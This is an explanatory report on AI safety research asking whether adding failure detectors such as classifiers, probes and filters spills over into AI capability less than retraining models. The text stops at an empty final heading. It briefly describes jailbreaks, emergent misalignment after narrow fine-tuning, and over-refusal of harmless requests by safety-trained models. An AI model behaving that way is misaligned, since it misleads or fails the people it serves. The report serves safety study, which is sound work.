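# Does detecting failures spill over into AI capability less than retraining models to avoid them?

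## What is being compared, and what counts as capability spillover?

Tail-robustness work is AI safety research on rare, extreme or adversarial cases. The name refers to the tails of a probability distribution, which represent improbable events. A developer who learns that a model fails in such a case has broadly two options. One is to add a detector, which flags bad inputs or outputs and leaves the model unchanged. The other is to train the model further so that it behaves better. Either kind of work may also make AI systems more capable in general, a spillover that people worried about the risks of very capable AI would rather their safety research avoid. Whether detectors cause less spillover depends a good deal on what one counts as spillover, though they seem less likely to cause it because they don't change the model.

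### A rare failure and two remedies

Take a chatbot that almost always declines to explain how to make chlorine gas. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They assign each query an elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that one sampled answer shows the harmful behaviour, and find that many queries have a probability that is tiny but not zero. If users send $n$ queries and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

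$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which they call the aggregate risk. Suppose every query had a probability of one in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would then catch the failure about once in a thousand tries, and the developer would probably release the model. A million queries would produce at least one harmful answer with a probability of 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast the worst-query risk, the largest $p_i$ among the $n$ queries. That number is closer to what an attacker cares about, because someone who finds the most effective prompt can send it again and again.

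The developer could put a classifier between the model and the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic, the maker of Claude. It reads each exchange as the model writes its answer and stops the ones that look like help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On production traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Adding a classifier doesn't change the model, which would still write the recipe on the same rare occasions, but the user would not see it.

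The developer could instead train the chatbot until it stops writing the recipe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of computer security jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards), up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of those techniques alone.

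Companies use both detection and retraining on the same model. OpenAI adds safety classifiers on top of Astra's trained refusals. For the related problem of a model that oversteps its authority, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment of the model "the primary lever" and monitoring an additional layer. So the practical question is whether the next piece of research should go into detection or retraining, and how much each would add to capability.

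The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is a trained model's mapping from inputs to outputs. A *detector* flags inputs, outputs or internal states as anomalous or harmful without changing the policy's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Retraining* is any further training that changes those weights to change the model's behaviour.

Both remedies aim to improve worst-case performance. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-stakes setting using a metric of average-case performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in deployment. The chlorine chatbot could have an excellent average and still fail catastrophically. A change that improves worst-case performance may lower average performance, leave it unchanged or raise it, and a rise counts as capability spillover.

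The distinction between detecting failures and retraining models to avoid them resembles an older one between monitoring and robustness. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines robustness as withstanding hazards and monitoring as identifying them. A robust self-driving car can handle a stop sign printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. A monitored car has an anomaly detector that flags unfamiliar scenes, triggers a fail-safe and alerts a human. Robustness work often leads to retraining, and monitoring work to a detector, but the two distinctions differ because the older one is based on the purpose of the work. The paper lists the detection of adversarial anomalies under robustness, for example.

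### Capabilities externalities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the standard account of spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some safety metric. Model B has a better score and the same general capability as A, while model C has a better score and is also more capable. They call C's extra capability a capabilities externality, which is another name for capability spillover. In their view, a more capable model may avoid failures more easily, but it may also do more damage when it goes wrong or someone misuses it. C's effect on overall safety is therefore unclear, and B is the clearer improvement.

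What counts as general capability? Roughly, for Hendrycks and Mazeika, accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision making in typical environments. They also offer a questionnaire with which researchers can assess their own papers, and it contains a much longer list:

- prediction, classification and state estimation (working out the condition of a system from observations);
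- generating data and compressing it;
- reasoning, planning, research and optimisation;
- supervised and self-supervised learning, the latter meaning learning from data without human labels;
- sequential decision making, open-ended goals and recursive self-improvement;
- efficiency and scalability;
- helpfulness, informativeness, carrying out clear instructions, and access to the internet.

This list is very broad. Because it includes helpfulness, a lot of ordinary chatbot training counts as capability work. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept this, reasoning that users prefer smarter models, so training on user preferences over general tasks tends to produce smarter models. The list also includes classification, which is awkward here because most detectors are classifiers. Whether a detector counts as capability work therefore has to depend on the qualifier "general". A component that recognises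 questions about nerve agents adds nothing to classification in general, while a new technique for training any classifier might.

They advise researchers to first measure how much the method improves the safety metric. For a detector, this is often the AUROC, the probability that it scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one, where 50% is chance. For a model under attack, it is accuracy on the attacked inputs. Researchers then measure how the method affects a correlate of general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, or reward in Atari games. Those correlates suit image classifiers and game-playing agents. Language models need others, but the same procedure applies.

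Hendrycks and Mazeika apply two standards to these measurements. The milder one is that the work should improve the balance between safety and capability. The stricter one, which they recommend to more cautious researchers, is that it should avoid general capability gains. Retraining that made a model far safer and very slightly more capable would meet only the milder standard. "Detectors spill less" can therefore mean less in total or less per unit of safety gained, and evidence for one reading does not necessarily support the other.

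### Three routes from safety work to capability

Comparing benchmark scores from before and after an intervention measures only the change in the researcher's own copy of the model. Spillover can also arise later, through what other people do. It helps to separate three routes to spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not make this division, but their paper has material on each route.

A *direct effect* occurs when a method makes the model, or the system around it, better at ordinary tasks. Adversarial training, or training on inputs chosen to make the model fail, is the obvious candidate. The best-known version, for image classifiers, has a negative direct effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that it lowers accuracy on clean images and requires considerably more computation. They add that other research found adversarial training improved the overall performance of pretrained language models,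 but they regard this as a one-off gain with limited room for more.

*Reuse* occurs when others use the method, the detector or the data to build more capable models. Anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data, might improve active learning, in which a model's uncertainty guides the choice of examples to learn from. Hendrycks and Mazeika raise this possibility but discount it because the two fields had shared little and this form of active learning was not very powerful. Such a judgement can go out of date, but measurements made at the time of publication cannot replace it because the reuse has not happened yet.

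Others can also reuse parts of a safety project that don't involve its safety idea, such as its software. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a project on steering text-game agents away from immoral actions, in which the researchers modified a popular software library to sample from a language model more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this as a small contribution to capabilities research, because other tools already gave similar speed-ups. By the same reasoning, spillover through any route is small if the capability gain would have happened anyway.

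A *release effect* occurs when a safeguard lets a company sell or deploy a capable model sooner or more widely. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first limited its Mythos-class models to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, plus safeguards that hand certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. These safeguards let more people use the model without making it more capable.

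Calling this a gain in general AI capability stretches the term, and the argument for it depends on what wider sales and use later lead to. The effect is also not unique to detectors. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened both the model's trained refusals and the monitoring around it.

General AI progress also improves detection, which is easy to mistake for spillover from detection to capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika plot ordinary image classifiers by accuracy and anomaly detection, and the more accurate ones tend to detect anomalies better. Pretraining, which developers use to make models more accurate, also helps with several robustness and monitoring goals. More recently, Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the more compute-intensive of Anthropic's classifiers on a newer small Claude model, with a more efficient pipeline, and it then needed a third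 as much compute. In all these cases, safety benefits from capability progress without contributing to it. Because a correlation between the two doesn't show which influences the other, finding spillover requires changing the safety method and measuring whether capability changes.

### Which side of the line?

This report classifies a method as retraining if it changes the policy's weights and as a detector if it does not. Anyone with access to the weights can check this. Sorting methods by whether they raise capability would have assumed from the start that detectors spill over less. Four kinds of method need some care to classify.

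Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research used adversarial training on a detector. A language model continued short story excerpts by one sentence, and a separate classifier was meant to reject continuations in which a character got hurt. Contractors wrote sentences describing injuries that slipped past the classifier, and the team trained the classifier on these and on further attacks over three rounds. Afterwards, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a new failure with a software tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Adversarial training usually counts as retraining in this comparison, but this experiment counts as detection because the team trained only the classifier and left the story generator's weights unchanged.

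Fine-tuning a classifier to recognise outliers can count as either detection or retraining, depending on what else the network does. Outlier Exposure, for example, can be used to train an image classifier to give unconfident answers to unfamiliar pictures. If the same network also does the everyday labelling, this is retraining, even though the aim is detection, because it changes the policy's weights. If a separate copy only flags outliers, that copy is a detector. The two cases can use the same data and training procedure, but everyday accuracy is at risk only when one network does both jobs.

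A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The ones in Cunningham and colleagues are linear. They take the activations $\psi$ at each point in the text and compute

$$\sigma(W^\top\psi+b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability of harm. Training fits only $W$ and $b$. The policy computes $\psi$ in any case, which is why the probe costs almost nothing to run. It is a detector, however deep inside the model it reads.

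The verdict would change if someone then used the probe's score as a training signal for the policy. A milder version of this is already normal practice. OpenAI says it monitors partly because monitoring shows where alignment could improve. In that case, the monitor is a detector, any later training on what it found is retraining, and the spillover from each should be assessed separately.

The hardest case is a filter that triggers a second attempt. Ziegler and colleagues set their classifier so strictly that it rejected 50–60% of proposed sentences, and the generator then tried again, up to 100 times. No weights changed, so this is a detector. But the generator and filter together map inputs to outputs differently from the generator alone, and the combination could in principle be better at ordinary work, which is why the definition of a direct effect includes the system around the model.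 In this experiment, the output filtered by the final classifier scored 49.4% against unfiltered output in human comparisons of quality, where 50% means no difference. That is the expected result for a filter that selects for the absence of injuries and not for better prose. The same expectation does not apply to a verifier, which is a filter that selects for correct answers.

When Fable 5's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model answers it, which makes the second attempt less promising. Users can turn off this switch to the weaker model. According to an Anthropic help page, a blocked request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message and retry. How much a filter could improve a system thus depends on what it selects for, which model answers next, and its rejection rate, the share of cases that it blocks, replaces or sends back. A filter with a rejection rate of 0.05%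 can hardly raise average quality through selection, whereas one that rejects half of all answers could raise it substantially.

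## Why might a detector spill less than retraining?

The simplest reason is that a detector leaves the model unchanged. Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued this in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts about safety research that doesn't advance capabilities. They wrote that most anomaly detection research tries to get a better anomaly score from a fixed model, and that keeping the model fixed largely avoids improving capabilities as a side effect. They made a similar point about calibration, which means matching a model's confidence to how often it is right. Many calibration methods adjust only the confidence of a fixed model, so its accuracy stays the same.

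But Hendrycks and Woodside said nearly the same about adversarial robustness, where a lot of the work consists of retraining. Almost no robustness method for images improves accuracy on ordinary pictures, so researchers can easily avoid externalities there too. They made an exception for text, because training a language model on examples that people had written by hand to fool it seemed to make it more capable in general, while automated attacks made little difference. They also expected that training a model to avoid gaining power would make it less capable by default, because it would have fewer options. They judged each field by whether progress on its safety problem would also help with general capabilities, rather than by whether it used detection or retraining. Leaving the model unchanged was one of several reasons for answering no.

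With a little arithmetic, the argument from fixed models also gives a ceiling on how much a detector can improve a system, while retraining has no such ceiling.

### How far a detector can move an average

Suppose a model answers a large set of questions and each answer earns a score between 0 and 1. A detector rejects a share $r$ of the answers. Something else then takes the place of each rejected answer, such as a refusal, a second attempt or an answer from another model. The remaining answers reach the user unchanged and earn the same scores as before. If the rejected answers had an average score of $m$ and their replacements have an average score of $m'$, the overall average changes by

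$$\Delta = r\,(m'-m).$$

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and therefore

$$|\Delta|\le r.$$

If a detector rejects 0.1% of the answers from a model that scored 80%, the new score will be between 79.9% and 80.1%, whatever the detector looks for and however sophisticated it is. Even if a far more capable model wrote the replacements, the score could reach 80.1% only if every rejected answer was worthless and every replacement was perfect. If the rejected answers were about as good as the others, perfect replacements would raise the score by 0.02 percentage points, while refusals that score zero would lower it by 0.08 points. The effect of a detector of dangerous content is probably closer to that loss, because the answers it blocks are often competent.

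The rejection rate has to come from the same questions as the average. Anthropic's figure of 0.05%, for example, comes from production traffic, and the same classifiers may well reject a much larger share of the answers in a virology exam. If they rejected a third, the bound for that exam would be 33 points, which is too loose to tell us much.

The score must also have a maximum, as benchmark scores do. The value of research may not have one. If one answer in a thousand contains a discovery worth more than the other 999 combined, a detector that affects only 0.1% of answers could still affect most of the value.

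The bound covers only the direct effect, so it places no limit on reuse or on the release effect. Hendrycks and Woodside mention a possible reuse of lie detection, which compares a model's statements with what it internally represents as true. It could uncover hidden knowledge and perhaps let people draw more advanced functionality out of the model. A lie detector used this way might never reject an answer, so its bound would be zero even though it had some spillover.

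### Trying again

When the replacement is another attempt by the same model, it's possible to say more precisely what happens to the policy. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, analyse a system that keeps sampling answers to a prompt until a filter accepts one. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the original model writes answer $y$, and let $b(y)$ be 1 if the filter accepts $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the filter rejects a share $r$ of the model's answers to this prompt, the system as a whole produces answers with probability

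$$g(y)=\frac{a(y)\,b(y)}{1-r}.$$

Filtering makes every acceptable answer more likely by the same factor, $1/(1-r)$, so it preserves the odds between any two acceptable answers and, in this sense, doesn't distort what the model knows. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If the filter accepts both sentences, the ratio stays at 100 to 1.

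A common measure of the distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines for distributions $P$ and $Q$ as

$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

It is zero when the two are identical. For the filtered system, the ratio inside the logarithm is $1/(1-r)$ for every answer that can occur, so the sum collapses to

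$$D_{KL}(g\,\|\,a)=-\ln(1-r).$$

At a rejection rate of 0.1%, the divergence is about 0.001, and the model needs 1.001 attempts per answer on average. A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers discards 99% of them, and the divergence can be up to 3.6 under the formula $\ln n-(n-1)/n$ from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024).

Kim and colleagues also prove that $g$ is the closest policy to the original, by this measure, among all policies that never produce a rejected answer. A retrained model that never produced one would therefore have to move at least as far from the original. Ordinary fine-tuning can't eliminate rejected answers entirely, because it never reduces the probability of any token to exactly zero. They also prove that, in general, no efficient model that writes one token at a time can reproduce $g$ exactly. The proof assumes the standard conjecture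 that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that can be checked efficiently but not found efficiently. It uses a contrived model that writes a hard puzzle followed by a guess at the solution, with a filter that keeps only the correct guesses. On real tasks, a retrained model might come close enough to $g$ that nobody would notice the difference.

Filtering is the least disruptive way to enforce a rule against unacceptable outputs if the developer can already write down which outputs those are, which can be hard. Kim and colleagues point out that their method can still produce undesirable outputs when the filter misjudges them. The formula for the divergence also applies to one prompt at a time, and rejection rates vary a lot between prompts. If a jailbreak makes the model misbehave every time, $r$ is 1 for that prompt and the system would keep trying forever, so it has to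 refuse or call on another model. The bound on the average score still holds in that case because it does not depend on where the replacements come from.

### What a weight update can reach

A model uses the same weights to respond to jailbreaks, tax questions and requests for poetry. When a developer changes those weights to fix a rare failure, any of the model's answers can change.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, give a formula for this. Suppose the developer takes one training step that makes a certain token more likely in context $u$. They ask how this changes the log-probability of some other token in another context, $o$. To a first approximation, the change is

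$$\Delta(o,u)\approx\eta\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\log\pi(o),\ \nabla_\theta\log\pi(u)\big\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and each gradient lists how strongly a small increase in each weight would raise the probability of that prediction. The angle brackets mean that one multiplies the two lists weight by weight and adds up the products. If the two predictions mostly want the weights to move in the same direction, learning $u$ also strengthens $o$. If they want opposite directions, learning $u$ weakens $o$. The second prediction stays put only if the products happen to cancel.

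The formula contains no term for how often $u$ comes up in deployment. A training example that represents one query in a million changes the weights in the same way as an example that represents half of all traffic, and the new weights then handle every query. The rarity of a failure therefore doesn't limit the side effects of retraining, as it does with a detector.

Some updates are riskier than others. Ren and colleagues define the energy of an update as

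$$E_u=1-2\pi(y_u)+\sum_j\pi(j)^2,$$

where $\pi(y_u)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the token it should learn, and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary. If the model gives that token a probability of 1% and another token 99%, the energy is 1.96, close to the maximum of 2. If it already gives the right token 99%, the energy is 0.0002. They link high energy to what they call collision, in which one or a few updates sharply reduce the model's confidence in something it used to predict. Forgetting can also happen by erosion, when many weak conflicts add up over the course of training.

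This suggests that the spillover from retraining depends on the kind of rare failure. A chatbot that already refuses a request 999,999 times in a million learns almost nothing from another example of a refusal. But when a jailbreak reliably works, retraining teaches the model a refusal that it had given a low probability. Retraining on the failures that attackers find is therefore likely to involve high-energy updates, though Ren and colleagues report that filtering out the updates with extreme energy reduces collision.

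The side effects can help or harm capability. Ren and colleagues used a more detailed version of their formula to choose the 5% of a set of school maths problems that should help a small language model most. After training on these, the model answered 63.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 61.0% after training on a random 5%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies an earlier formula of the same kind to a harmful side effect, over-refusal, where a safety-trained model turns down harmless requests.

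Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on a test of honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%.

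The training data's apparent purpose seems to matter more than its literal content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues first found broad misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure computer code, and that it largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The 2026 paper traces the effect to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before any fine-tuning. Removing these directions throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while adding them to a model without that training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so broadly.

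These experiments taught models to behave badly and measured their conduct, so they don't show that safety training makes models more capable. They do show that a small, specialised training set can change a large share of the answers to questions it never covered, so retraining in general has no equivalent of the rejection-rate bound. The lack of a bound doesn't mean that retraining has a large effect on capability. The effect could be negative on average, as it was for adversarially trained image classifiers, and retraining would then add less capability than a detector that left the average unchanged. The theory favours detectors if one wants a guaranteed limit on spillover, but it doesn't settle which remedy adds more capability in a typical case.

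### Penalising distance from the original model

Developers can recover part of the guarantee. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The developer can subtract a penalty for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes divergence. If the retrained model has an average divergence of $D$ on some set of prompts, then Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that its average score on those prompts has changed by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$.

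This limit is much weaker than the one for a filter. At a divergence of 0.001, a filter can move the average by up to 0.1 percentage points, while a retrained model could move it by up to 2.2 points. To guarantee that retraining changes the average by no more than 0.1 points, the developer would have to keep the divergence below 0.000002. The filter's limit is tighter because all of its divergence comes from removing a known share of the answers, whereas retraining may have shifted probability between any answers, including from wrong ones to right ones.

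Pinsker's inequality also applies only to the prompts on which the developer measured the divergence. For other prompts, the evidence has to come from experiments. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied how much models forget when they learn something new. The study first trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones. The network's divergence from the original on the digits predicted how much worse it became at recognising clothing, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (where 1 is a perfect fit). The study also trained language models on maths, science questions or tool use and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks, where the $R^2$ was 0.71.

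Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, even without an explicit penalty. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, which keeps the model close to the original. In the small network, supervised training on labels designed to minimise divergence did even better than reinforcement learning.

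The link between divergence and forgetting looks weaker in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets. In a straight-line fit, divergence would account for about 27% of the variation in forgetting, and greater divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Both papers also looked for losses on other tasks, whereas capability spillover is a gain. It seems reasonable to expect that a model that has barely changed won't have gained much either, but neither paper tested this directly.

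A penalty on divergence from the original model also makes the failure harder to fix. If a jailbreak works 99% of the time, a policy that never falls for it must have a divergence of at least $-\ln(0.01)$, or 4.6, on that prompt. The developer therefore wants a loose limit on divergence for the jailbreak and a strict one for everything else, but can apply the strict limit only to prompts that someone thought to include.

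### When rare errors add up

So far, a rare failure has affected a single answer. An AI agent that carries out a long task may take hundreds of steps, and one bad step can spoil the whole thing. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each succeeds with a probability of 99.9% independently of the others, and any error is fatal. The agent completes the task with a probability of

$$0.999^{500}\approx 61\%.$$

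If each step succeeds 99.99% of the time, the overall success rate rises to 95%, a gain of more than 34 percentage points from an improvement of less than a tenth of a point per step.

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe such changes in "nines of reliability". A success probability $p$ has $-\log_{10}(1-p)$ nines, so 99.9% has three and 99.99% has four. They were thinking of catastrophes, where under simple assumptions an extra nine makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. The same arithmetic applies to an agent's everyday tasks. If its success rate per step rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the longest task it completes at least half the time grows from about 690 steps to about 6,900, which is a large gain in general capability on almost any definition.

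A detector could produce this gain without changing the model. If it catches nine out of ten bad steps and the agent then gets them right, the error rate per step falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. The detector rejects only 0.09% of steps, but it intervenes at least once in 36% of tasks. If the score measures task completion, the rejection rate in the bound is 36%, so the bound still holds but is no longer very reassuring. Retraining that made each step equally reliable would produce the same gain.

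The gain depends on the agent trying again. A detector that only stops the agent leaves the success rate at 61% at best, because failed tasks become abandoned ones. False alarms can push the rate much lower. If the detector wrongly halts one good step in a thousand, it will stop 39% of runs that would otherwise have been flawless. Trying again also works only if the agent can undo the step, which it can't do after emailing the wrong person, and if the mistake is unlikely to recur. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may repeat the same error every time. Real agents also notice and correct some of their own mistakes, so the gain from an extra nine is probably smaller than this calculation implies.

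Many of the failures that interest safety researchers have little to do with finishing tasks. A filter for nerve agent recipes won't help an AI complete a 500-step accounting job, and neither will training the AI to refuse requests for them. But deleting the wrong files is dangerous and also ruins the job, so preventing it would make the AI more capable over long tasks, whether the developer retrains it or uses a detector and lets it try again.

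## What do correlations between safety and capability scores show?

Theory leaves the typical case open, and the easiest data to collect come from existing models. Researchers give many models the same safety and capability tests, then check whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. The correlations show which safety scores tend to rise as models become more capable. They show much less about how detectors compare with retraining, because a developer can often raise the same safety score with either.

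### From benchmark scores to a correlation

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is a large study of this kind. The title is their word for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. The team, which includes Hendrycks and Mazeika, is different from the Ren and colleagues who analysed weight updates.

They began with a table of scores that had a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, which covered areas such as school maths, medical exams and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores would not count for more.

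They then computed the table's first principal component. This is a list of weights $v_j$, one per benchmark, that makes the weighted totals differ as much as possible between models. If $B_{ij}$ is the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$, the model's capability score is

$$c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}v_j.$$

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Llama-3 70B Instruct, for example, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presented the paper on the forum LessWrong. In the comments, adamk explained that the method gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, and said he suspected a plain average would lead to very similar conclusions.

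Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by a safety score, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree. They write it as a percentage, where 100% means the same order, −100% means the reverse order, and 0% means no overall tendency either way. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the capability score instead of the principal component.

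The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

### Hard questions and jailbreaks

Tests of adversarial robustness produced very different correlations. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. For gradient attacks, which calculate tiny changes to the pixels that will fool a particular classifier, the correlation was −41.8%, meaning that more accurate classifiers tended to be easier to fool in this way.

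These results come from 63 models, all adversarially trained. The negative correlation only reflects differences among those models, so we can't infer from it how adversarial training affects a classifier's accuracy.

Language models showed a similar split. For ANLI, people wrote questions about whether one sentence follows from another, aiming to fool the best models of the time. Its correlation with capability was 81.5%. For three sets of jailbreaks, the correlations ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%. AdvGLUE adds typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences to questions from an older benchmark. Its correlation was 65.5%, but the original questions already had a correlation of 61.7%, so the attacks did little to make it a separate test of safety.

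The high figure for ANLI fits what Hendrycks and Woodside suspected about training on hand-written attacks, but one of the three jailbreak sets also uses templates that people wrote, and its correlation was −31.4%. The model's task may matter more than who wrote the attack. ANLI and ImageNet-A require it to answer hard questions correctly, as capability benchmarks do. To resist a jailbreak, it has to decline a request that it may be able to fulfil, and that depends on how its developer trained it.

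Ren and colleagues suggest a similar distinction among ethics tests. A test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations had a correlation of 82.2% with capability scores, while a test of whether models avoid simply repeating the user's opinions had a correlation of −66.8%. But Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring the correlations, because plausible arguments had predicted them poorly.

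It is safer to read the jailbreak figures as showing no clear relationship with capability than as evidence that capable models are easier to jailbreak. With 26 unrelated models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty, and only one of the three sets has a correlation that large. Several of the models also come from the same families, which further weakens the evidence.

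### Accuracy inside a calibration score

For calibration, the correlation depends almost entirely on the metric. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for language models and 98.5% for image classifiers. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error compares each level of confidence with how often the model is right at that level. Its correlation with accuracy was 20.1% for language models and 15.2% for image classifiers.

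A little algebra explains the difference. Suppose a model reports confidence $c$ in its answer, and let $a(c)$ be the share of answers it gets right when it reports that confidence. The expected squared gap then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a(c)-c)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\big].$$

The first part is the calibration error, whose square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part, called refinement, shrinks towards zero as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, and doesn't measure how well the reported confidence matches that accuracy.

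A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always claims to be 99% sure would have a Brier score of $0.0081+0.09$, or about 0.098. A weaker model that answers 60% correctly and always claims to be 60% sure would be perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would be $0+0.24$. Since lower is better, the overconfident model scores better on this measure, even though its RMS calibration error is 0.09 and the weaker model's is 0.

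If a developer corrects the first model's confidence from 99% to 90% and changes nothing else, the model's squared gap falls from 0.098 to 0.09, but it still gets the same questions right. The score improves without any change in accuracy, even though the two have a 95.5% correlation. Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but it misleads when they compare different models.

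### Do accurate classifiers make good detectors?

*Safetywashing* leaves out anomaly detection and other areas that lacked well-established benchmarks, which is a large gap for a comparison between detectors and retraining. Ren and colleagues note that anomaly detection researchers commonly hold the model constant, but they doubt that such norms last. Early research on blurred and otherwise corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, and later work gradually stopped using them. If a popular detection score also rises with general capability, researchers will be tempted to raise it by building a more capable model.

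In Hendrycks and Mazeika's ImageNet plot, detection tends to improve as classification accuracy rises. Extending the trend line to a perfect classifier gives a detection AUROC of only about 88%. A straight line is a crude guide so far beyond the data, but it suggests that accuracy alone won't produce an excellent detector. The plot also shows that detection can improve without a substantial gain in accuracy.

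Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found a stronger link in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained classifiers on some classes of picture and tested whether they could also detect pictures from classes they had never seen. The simplest detector treats a picture as unfamiliar if the classifier isn't confident in any of its answers. Across several small datasets, accuracy on the known classes had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting unknown ones. (Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, with 1 as the maximum.) Differences between the datasets probably explain some of that correlation, since both tasks are easier with handwritten digits than with photographs. On ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't, and within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99.

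Vaze and colleagues also went beyond correlation by training a classifier for longer, with more varied distortions of the pictures and softer labels, which improved both its accuracy and its ability to spot unknown classes. When they also slightly changed the confidence score, this approach beat the best specialised methods on four of six benchmarks. So capability work can improve detection, and a researcher who cares only about the detection score has a reason to build a better classifier. But they borrowed these training techniques from ordinary image recognition, so detection research didn't give the rest of the field anything new in this case.

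In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found almost no overall correlation between a model's accuracy and how well detectors worked on it (Spearman correlation 0.04). They tested 21 detectors, none of which changed the model's weights, on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that developers had trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the original recipe, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08.

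Most of the versions below 76.19% accuracy had undergone adversarial training, which lowered their accuracy and seems to have made anomalies harder to detect. Among the most accurate versions, training methods such as blending two pictures raised accuracy but reduced the internal differences that many detectors rely on. Krumpl and colleagues argue that earlier studies did not separate the effects of training from those of network size and design. Their study mainly covers one design, though a preliminary check on vision transformers, a newer kind of network, confirmed the main findings.

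They also measured whether anomaly detectors can tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, which bears directly on spillover. A detector based on the classifier's confidence did this with an AUROC of 84.75%, so it might help a system pick better answers. Another detector, GRAM, which uses statistics from layers throughout the network, scored 50.03%, which is no better than chance, although it separated familiar pictures from anomalies with an AUROC of about 90%. A system that tried again whenever GRAM raised an alarm would therefore not be selecting for correct answers.

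### Newer language models

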